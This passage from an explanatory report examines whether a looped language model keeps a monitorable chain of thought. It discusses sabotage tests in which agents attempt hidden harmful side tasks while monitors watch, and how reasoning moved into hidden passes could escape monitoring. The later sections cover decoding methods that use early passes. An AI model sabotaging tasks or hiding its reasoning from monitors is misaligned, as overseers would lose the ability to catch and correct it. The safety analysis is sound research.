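Because the comparison uses the same weights at every depth, it isolates what extra passes do when the model runs, but not what the loop did during training. If training with a loop taught the model to write less about its plans, it would do so with one pass as well as with five, and the comparison would show no difference. Finding such an effect would require a second model trained the same way without a loop. The lab had an unlooped version for its cost comparison, so the experiment is feasible.

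Other parts of the training could also affect how well the model can be monitored. If Inkling 2 Mini's larger teacher wrote the text the lab used for retraining, OpenAI's finding about model-generated data may apply whether or not the model loops.

### Tests of sabotage

A model acting as an agent can do harm through its actions, and a monitor has to notice in time. In a typical sabotage test, an agent carries out an ordinary task and also has an opportunity or an instruction to carry out a harmful one. A monitor looks for signs of the harmful task. Testers can score how often the agent completes the harmful task, how often the monitor misses it, or both together.

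The variable-loop model's scores on the lab's tests of agentic sabotage did not trend upward as the number of passes rose. This result is somewhat informative because the model became a much better agent between one pass and three. Its DeepSWE score rose from almost nothing to 47.4%, and it got much better at web research. If only a lack of general competence had held the model back from sabotage, its sabotage scores should have risen too.

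The model hardly improved as an agent between three passes and five, so a flat result in that range is weaker evidence. It may only reflect that the extra passes changed little about how the model carries out tasks.

A flat trend also does not mean a low score. A model that sabotaged a fifth of its tasks at every setting would show no trend but would still be unsafe. Conversely, if a small model almost never succeeds at sabotage, its score stays near zero whatever the loop does, so the test cannot detect an effect that might appear in a more capable model.

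Chance can hide a small trend too. Suppose testers ran 100 tasks at each setting and the true rate was 20%. Each score would have a standard error of 4 points, and the difference between two settings would have a standard error of nearly 6, so a real increase of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. More tasks, or a steady pattern over many settings, would make a small effect easier to see.

### Inside the passes

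The last part of the study covers mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to use a model's weights and hidden states to work out what it is computing. This matters more for a looped model, because steps that no longer appear in the chain of thought may still leave traces in the hidden state.

The variable-loop model suits this kind of research because layer 10 has the same weights on every pass. If the layer behaves differently on the third pass than on the first, the cause must be the state it receives. In an ordinary 48-layer model, a researcher comparing layer 10 with layer 34 would also have to account for their different weights.

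Training with different numbers of passes should also let researchers decode the state after each pass, as Cui and Ye did with Huginn. A monitor could read these decoded states alongside the chain of thought, though they might not show a plan that doesn't affect the next word. Inkling 2 Mini was trained with a fixed three passes, so its training didn't require the states after the first and second passes to be decodable.

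### From a small model to a large one

The press reported the lab's own warning. Constantin presented the loss of written reasoning as a trade-off for the model's better performance. How bad the trade-off is depends on the alternative to the looped model.

One alternative to a looped model is an equally capable ordinary model. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects evidence that models with lower perplexity before fine-tuning can do more without written reasoning after it. By this account, any method that makes a model better at predicting text also makes its chain of thought less necessary. Extra passes usually lower perplexity, so an equally large improvement from any other method might also have produced part of the rise from 16 to 37 seconds.

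draganover argues, however, that architectural improvements can increase unwritten reasoning further, and gives Astra's reported loop as an example. To check this for Inkling 2 Mini, the lab could compare a looped and an unlooped model with equal perplexity. If the looped one had a longer horizon, looping would have a cost for monitoring beyond that of general progress. If the horizons were equal, a developer who gave up looping but reached the same perplexity with a larger model would gain nothing in monitorability. The post asks all leading labs to publish how their models' no-CoT horizons relate to perplexity, as OpenAI has done.

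The evidence is also limited by the size of the variable-loop model, which uses a few billion weights per token. The most worrying forms of sabotage require planning that the model may not be capable of, with or without a loop. A larger model might use the same three passes very differently.

The training may matter even more. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right answer, however it gets there. A model with at most five passes can move only a limited amount of its reasoning out of the text. A model trained with fifty could move much more, and training would push it to do so if its developer also penalised long answers. The lab's results show that a model that loops a few times can keep a legible chain of thought. They give no direct evidence about a model trained with many more passes and a length penalty, so they don't establish that looped models in general can be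 monitored reliably.

There is no agreed standard for how much unwritten reasoning is acceptable. Redwood Research wants companies to publish which architectures they think could greatly increase hidden reasoning, what evidence from stress tests would convince them that such an architecture does not reduce monitorability, and how they would weigh performance against monitorability. The lab's tests are the kind of evidence that such a policy would call for. Without a threshold, though, readers could be reassured that 37 seconds is short or worried by the 2.3-fold increase.

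The tests are also the lab's own, and it has an interest in showing that its new design is safe. Because it released the weights, other researchers can repeat the tests at each number of passes and add harder ones. ggml-org, the group behind a popular program for running models at home, has published a compressed version that needs a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. The licence may discourage some of this work. Local Model Watch left out some of its measurements because of it.

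## Since the release: using the early passes to decode better and faster

Inkling 2 Mini produces a hidden state after each of its three passes, but ordinary decoding uses only the last one. Decoding an earlier state, as Cui and Ye did with Huginn, gives another prediction of the same next token, usually a worse one. Other researchers, working mostly with Ouro and Huginn, use these early predictions to pick better tokens or generate text faster.

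### Steering away from the first pass

Contrastive decoding favours tokens that a strong model scores higher than a weak model does. The weak model is usually a separate, smaller one, but in a looped model the prediction from an early pass can be used instead. Two teams published methods based on this idea in autumn 2026, both called LoopCD.

The version from Apple appears in Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*. Its basic formula is:

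z′ = z(R) + ω × (z(R) − z(1))

Here z(R) and z(1) are a token's logits (its scores before conversion to probabilities) after the last and first passes, respectively. The constant ω sets how far to continue in the direction from z(1) to z(R).

Suppose a looped model is continuing "The keys to the cabinet". After the first pass, "is" has a logit of 1.8 and "are" has 0.5. After the last pass, "is" has 2.1 and "are" has 2.0. Ordinary decoding would pick "is" by a narrow margin, although the logit for "are" rose much more between the two passes. Setting ω = 0.5 adds half of each logit's rise to its final value, so "is" goes to 2.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.25 and "are" to 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.75. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "are" rises from 48% to 62%.

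Liu and colleagues found a real case of this in Ouro's smaller model. The question was which natural disaster leaves a narrow path of destruction through a forest. "An earthquake" led clearly after the first pass but by less than 0.01 after the last, and LoopCD moved "a tornado" ahead of it.

The formula can act on logits or on hidden states. The logit variant has to run the post-loop layers and the output step a second time. This adds 1% to 2% to Ouro's computation and 2% to 4% to Huginn's, but 31% in a model with 17 layers after its loop. In Inkling 2 Mini, rerunning layers 19 to 24 would add about 9%, by the earlier estimate of its layers' computation, and the output step would add more. The hidden-state variant combines the two states before those layers, so it adds almost no computation. For this variant, Liu and colleagues used Huginn's sixth or seventh state instead of its first, because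 Huginn starts from random numbers and the first state still contains much of that noise.

The strength can be fixed or adaptive. The adaptive rule multiplies a maximum strength by one minus the gap between the two most likely tokens' probabilities. It applies 96% of the maximum when those probabilities are 52% and 48%, but only 8% when they are 95% and 3%.

### Where scores rose and where they fell

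Liu and colleagues describe the gains as consistent, but some scores fell:

| Model and test | Variant | Ordinary decoding | LoopCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2024 | logits, adaptive | 61.9% | 73.3% |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2025 | logits, adaptive | 49.6% | 56.9% |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench (competition problems) | logits, adaptive | 64.1% | 67.3% |
| Huginn, HumanEval | hidden states, fixed | 22.6% | 31.7% |
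| Huginn, GSM8K | logits, fixed | 42.9% | 41.6% |
| Ouro 1.4B, WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | logits, adaptive | 70.8% | 68.4% |
| Looped-Qwen3, AIME 2024 | logits, adaptive | 64.8% | 61.0% |

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the largest gain in the table is between three and four problems. But both of Ouro's reasoning models improved on all three mathematics tests, so luck is unlikely to explain the gains. On multiple-choice tests, the average gain was at most 1.6 points.

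LoopCD mainly changes close decisions. On ARC-Challenge, it added 6 to 13 points on the fifth of questions where each model was least confident, and at most 0.4 on the fifth where the model was most confident. But when a model writes a long answer, each changed token affects everything after it, and too strong an adjustment ruins the text. With ω = 1, Ouro's smaller model lost 20 points on GSM8K.

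Looped-Qwen3 repeats the four middle layers of an ordinary model without further training. It was the only model whose average score on the mathematics tests fell, although it was more likely to get at least one of ten attempts right. Inkling 2 Mini was trained with the loop, but always with three passes, so neither Ouro's gains nor Looped-Qwen3's drop is a safe guide to how it would do on mathematics.

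Liu and colleagues also report that LoopCD with half the passes matches or beats ordinary decoding with all of them, while using 22.5% to 48.2% less computation. They tested this only on multiple-choice questions, where halving the passes without LoopCD lowered the average score by just 0.2 to 1.3 points. Much of the saving therefore comes from dropping passes that did little on these tests.

### The other LoopCD

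*LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026), from the Korean university POSTECH, had presented a method of the same name in September. The method scores each token as log p(last) − λ × log p(early), where p is the token's probability after the given pass and λ is the weight given to the early pass. It also excludes tokens whose probability after the last pass is too low. Apart from that exclusion, the formula ranks tokens exactly as Apple's does when ω = λ/(1 − λ), so the paper's λ of 0.3 corresponds to an ω of about 0.43.

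The methods differ mainly in which early pass they use. Apple's logit variant uses the first. Yu and colleagues got their best results on Huginn with the eighth of 32 passes, which raised its GSM8K score from 33.2% to 36.4%. With the twentieth, the score was slightly lower than with ordinary decoding. With the best settings for each test, Huginn gained 3.4 points on GSM8K and 6.1 on HumanEval, and Ouro 1.4B gained 2.4 and 4.9. Generation slowed by only 1% to 2%. The eighth pass may suit written reasoning better than the first, which would explain why Apple's version lowered Huginn's GSM8K score. But the teams used different prompts and scoring, so the comparison is inconclusive.

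Yu and colleagues trace most of the gain to what they call hard tokens, where the model becomes confident early and then partly reverses itself. These tokens make up 10% to 15% of Huginn's written reasoning and are often numbers, arithmetic signs or words such as "So". Applying LoopCD only to hard tokens raised the GSM8K score by 2.5 points, compared with 3.2 points when it was applied to every token.

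### LoopCD on Inkling 2 Mini

On 24 November 2026, four days after the release, Ruixiang Zhang, who co-wrote the Apple paper, reported that LoopCD raised Inkling 2 Mini's AA-Omniscience score from −9.0 to −3.4 and its non-hallucination rate from 66.5% to 71.8%.

AA-Omniscience adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives none when the model declines, then scales the total to 100 questions. The non-hallucination rate covers only the questions the model didn't get right, and is the share of those on which it avoided a wrong answer, usually by declining.

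Both figures can improve without the model answering more questions correctly. Suppose a model answers 20 questions in 100 correctly, gets 29 wrong and declines 51. Its score is −9 and its non-hallucination rate is 51/80, or 64%. If it then declines six of the questions it used to get wrong, the score rises to −3 and the rate to 71%, with the same 20 correct answers. Counts of correct, wrong and declined answers would show whether this happened.

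The two figures together are enough to estimate those counts, provided Zhang used the standard definitions. If c is the percentage of right answers and w the percentage of wrong ones, then before LoopCD:

c − w = −9.0

w = 0.335 × (100 − c)

Solving these, and the matching pair for LoopCD, gives the following, with the changes calculated before rounding:

| Per 100 questions | Ordinary decoding | LoopCD | Change |
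|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 18.4 | 19.3 | +1.0 |
| Wrong | 27.4 | 22.7 | −4.6 |
| Declined or partly answered | 54.3 | 57.9 | +3.6 |

By this estimate, more than four fifths of the improvement came from giving fewer wrong answers. One more right answer per 100 could be chance, depending on how many questions Zhang used. LoopCD leaves the weights unchanged, so at most it would help the model produce facts that its weights already hold. This agrees with the lab's finding that extra passes leave the variable-loop model's factual scores flat.

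Giving fewer wrong answers is still useful, particularly in a small model that has to look many things up, but simpler methods may have the same effect. The logit variant makes likely tokens more likely, much as a lower sampling temperature does. Comparisons with ordinary decoding at a lower temperature, and with a prompt that tells the model to decline when unsure, would help show what the early pass contributes.

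Zhang's result does suggest that Inkling 2 Mini's early states contain usable information, even though its training didn't require them to.

### Drafting with one pass and checking with all of them

Early predictions can also save time. In speculative decoding, a fast drafter predicts several tokens and the full model checks them together, as Inkling 2 Mini does with DSpark. A looped model can draft for itself by making fewer passes. In tests on the looped Llama 3.2 built by McLeish and colleagues, *LoopSpec* (2026) found that the first pass picked the same token as the full model more than 86% of the time on GSM8K. The first pass is also the start of the full computation, so little of the drafting work is wasted. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) keeps the early states and resumes from them when it checks a draft.

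These methods get only one new token from each early prediction. Suleymanzade, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors*, trained a single pass to guess several at once. Their method, Floodgates, works like this:

1. The software adds a row of identical placeholders after the latest token.
2. The looped layers run once over all the placeholders together. For the earlier text, they read the keys and values from its last pass, which are already in the KV cache.
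3. The output step reads one guessed token from each placeholder.
4. The full model checks the guesses with all its passes. It keeps those before the first mismatch and replaces the mismatched token with its own choice.

Ordinary training teaches a pass to predict only the next token, so Floodgates adds a small set of weights, about 61 million in Ouro 1.4B, that are active only during drafting. The full model is therefore unchanged, and it writes the same text as before when it always picks the most likely token.

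Suleymanzade and colleagues tested seven models. These are their results on MATH-500 for a single user:

| Model | Passes | Tokens per check | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 4 | 7.0 | 4.7 times |
| Ouro 2.6B | 4 | 9.0 | 6.0 times |
| Ouro 1.4B Thinking | 4 | 5.5 | 3.7 times |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking | 4 | 5.5 | 3.7 times |
| Looped Llama 3.2 | 32 | 28.5 | 7.0 times |
| Huginn | 32 | 26.6 | 6.2 times |
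| Looped TinyLlama | 32 | 26.0 | 7.8 times |

The 32-pass models used up to 24 more passes to improve each draft, which is worthwhile only if each pass is a small part of the full computation. The speedup also shrinks when a server handles many users at once. With as many users as would fit in memory, Floodgates produced 2.1 times as much text as ordinary decoding on Ouro 1.4B and 2.7 times as much on Ouro 2.6B.

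Floodgates still alternates between drafting and checking. In December, *LoopD* (Shiwei Liu, 2026) described a method that does both at once. In a single step, it drafts a block of tokens with one pass and runs earlier tokens through their later passes. If the full model rejects a draft, LoopD can continue without a pause by using ordinary early predictions instead. On Ouro 1.4B, it ran up to 5.76 times as fast as ordinary decoding, with identical output.

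LoopD beat LoopSpec and a method called LoopAhead on all five of its benchmarks. Two methods have the name LoopAhead. The one in *LoopAhead* (2026) trains a drafter to read the early states, while the one in *Meet the Future Halfway* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs no training. It is unclear whether LoopD is faster than Floodgates, because speedups depend heavily on the software. On MATH-500, Floodgates sped up Ouro 1.4B by 4.7 times in one setup and 5.5 times in another, with the same number of tokens per check. LoopD's approach also has a drawback on busy servers because, according to Suleymanzade and colleagues, methods that process tokens at different depths together have to keep a separate cache for each depth.

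### The drafter that comes with Inkling 2 Mini

Floodgates tested seven models, but not Inkling 2 Mini, and LoopD's main results are for Ouro 1.4B. Thinking Machines Lab instead supplies DSpark, a separate drafter that Hugging Face says adds speed and uses a little more memory.

On Ouro 1.4B, Floodgates was faster than the separate drafters that Suleymanzade and colleagues trained for comparison. It got seven or more tokens per check and a speedup of 5.5 times, while the best of those drafters, a five-layer network called DFlash, got about five tokens per check and a speedup of just over four times. DFlash used far less computation, though, running 5% as many layers as the full model, compared with 25% for Floodgates.

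Drafting with one pass would take a larger share of an ordinary step's time in Inkling 2 Mini than in Ouro. A single pass, with the layers before and after the loop, takes 24 of the usual 48 layer runs, so a draft and a check together would take about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary step. If Inkling 2 Mini accepted as many tokens as Ouro did, the speedup would be 4.7 to 5.1 times, compared with 4.4 to 4.9 for a separate drafter like DFlash. These figures ignore the extra experts the model must read to check several tokens together, which would slow both methods.

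Inkling 2 Mini might also draft less accurately than Ouro. Suleymanzade and colleagues attribute much of their speedup to training a model to predict from its early passes as well as its last. Inkling 2 Mini didn't require this training because it uses a fixed three passes. The variable-loop model, trained with up to five passes, would probably suit Floodgates better.
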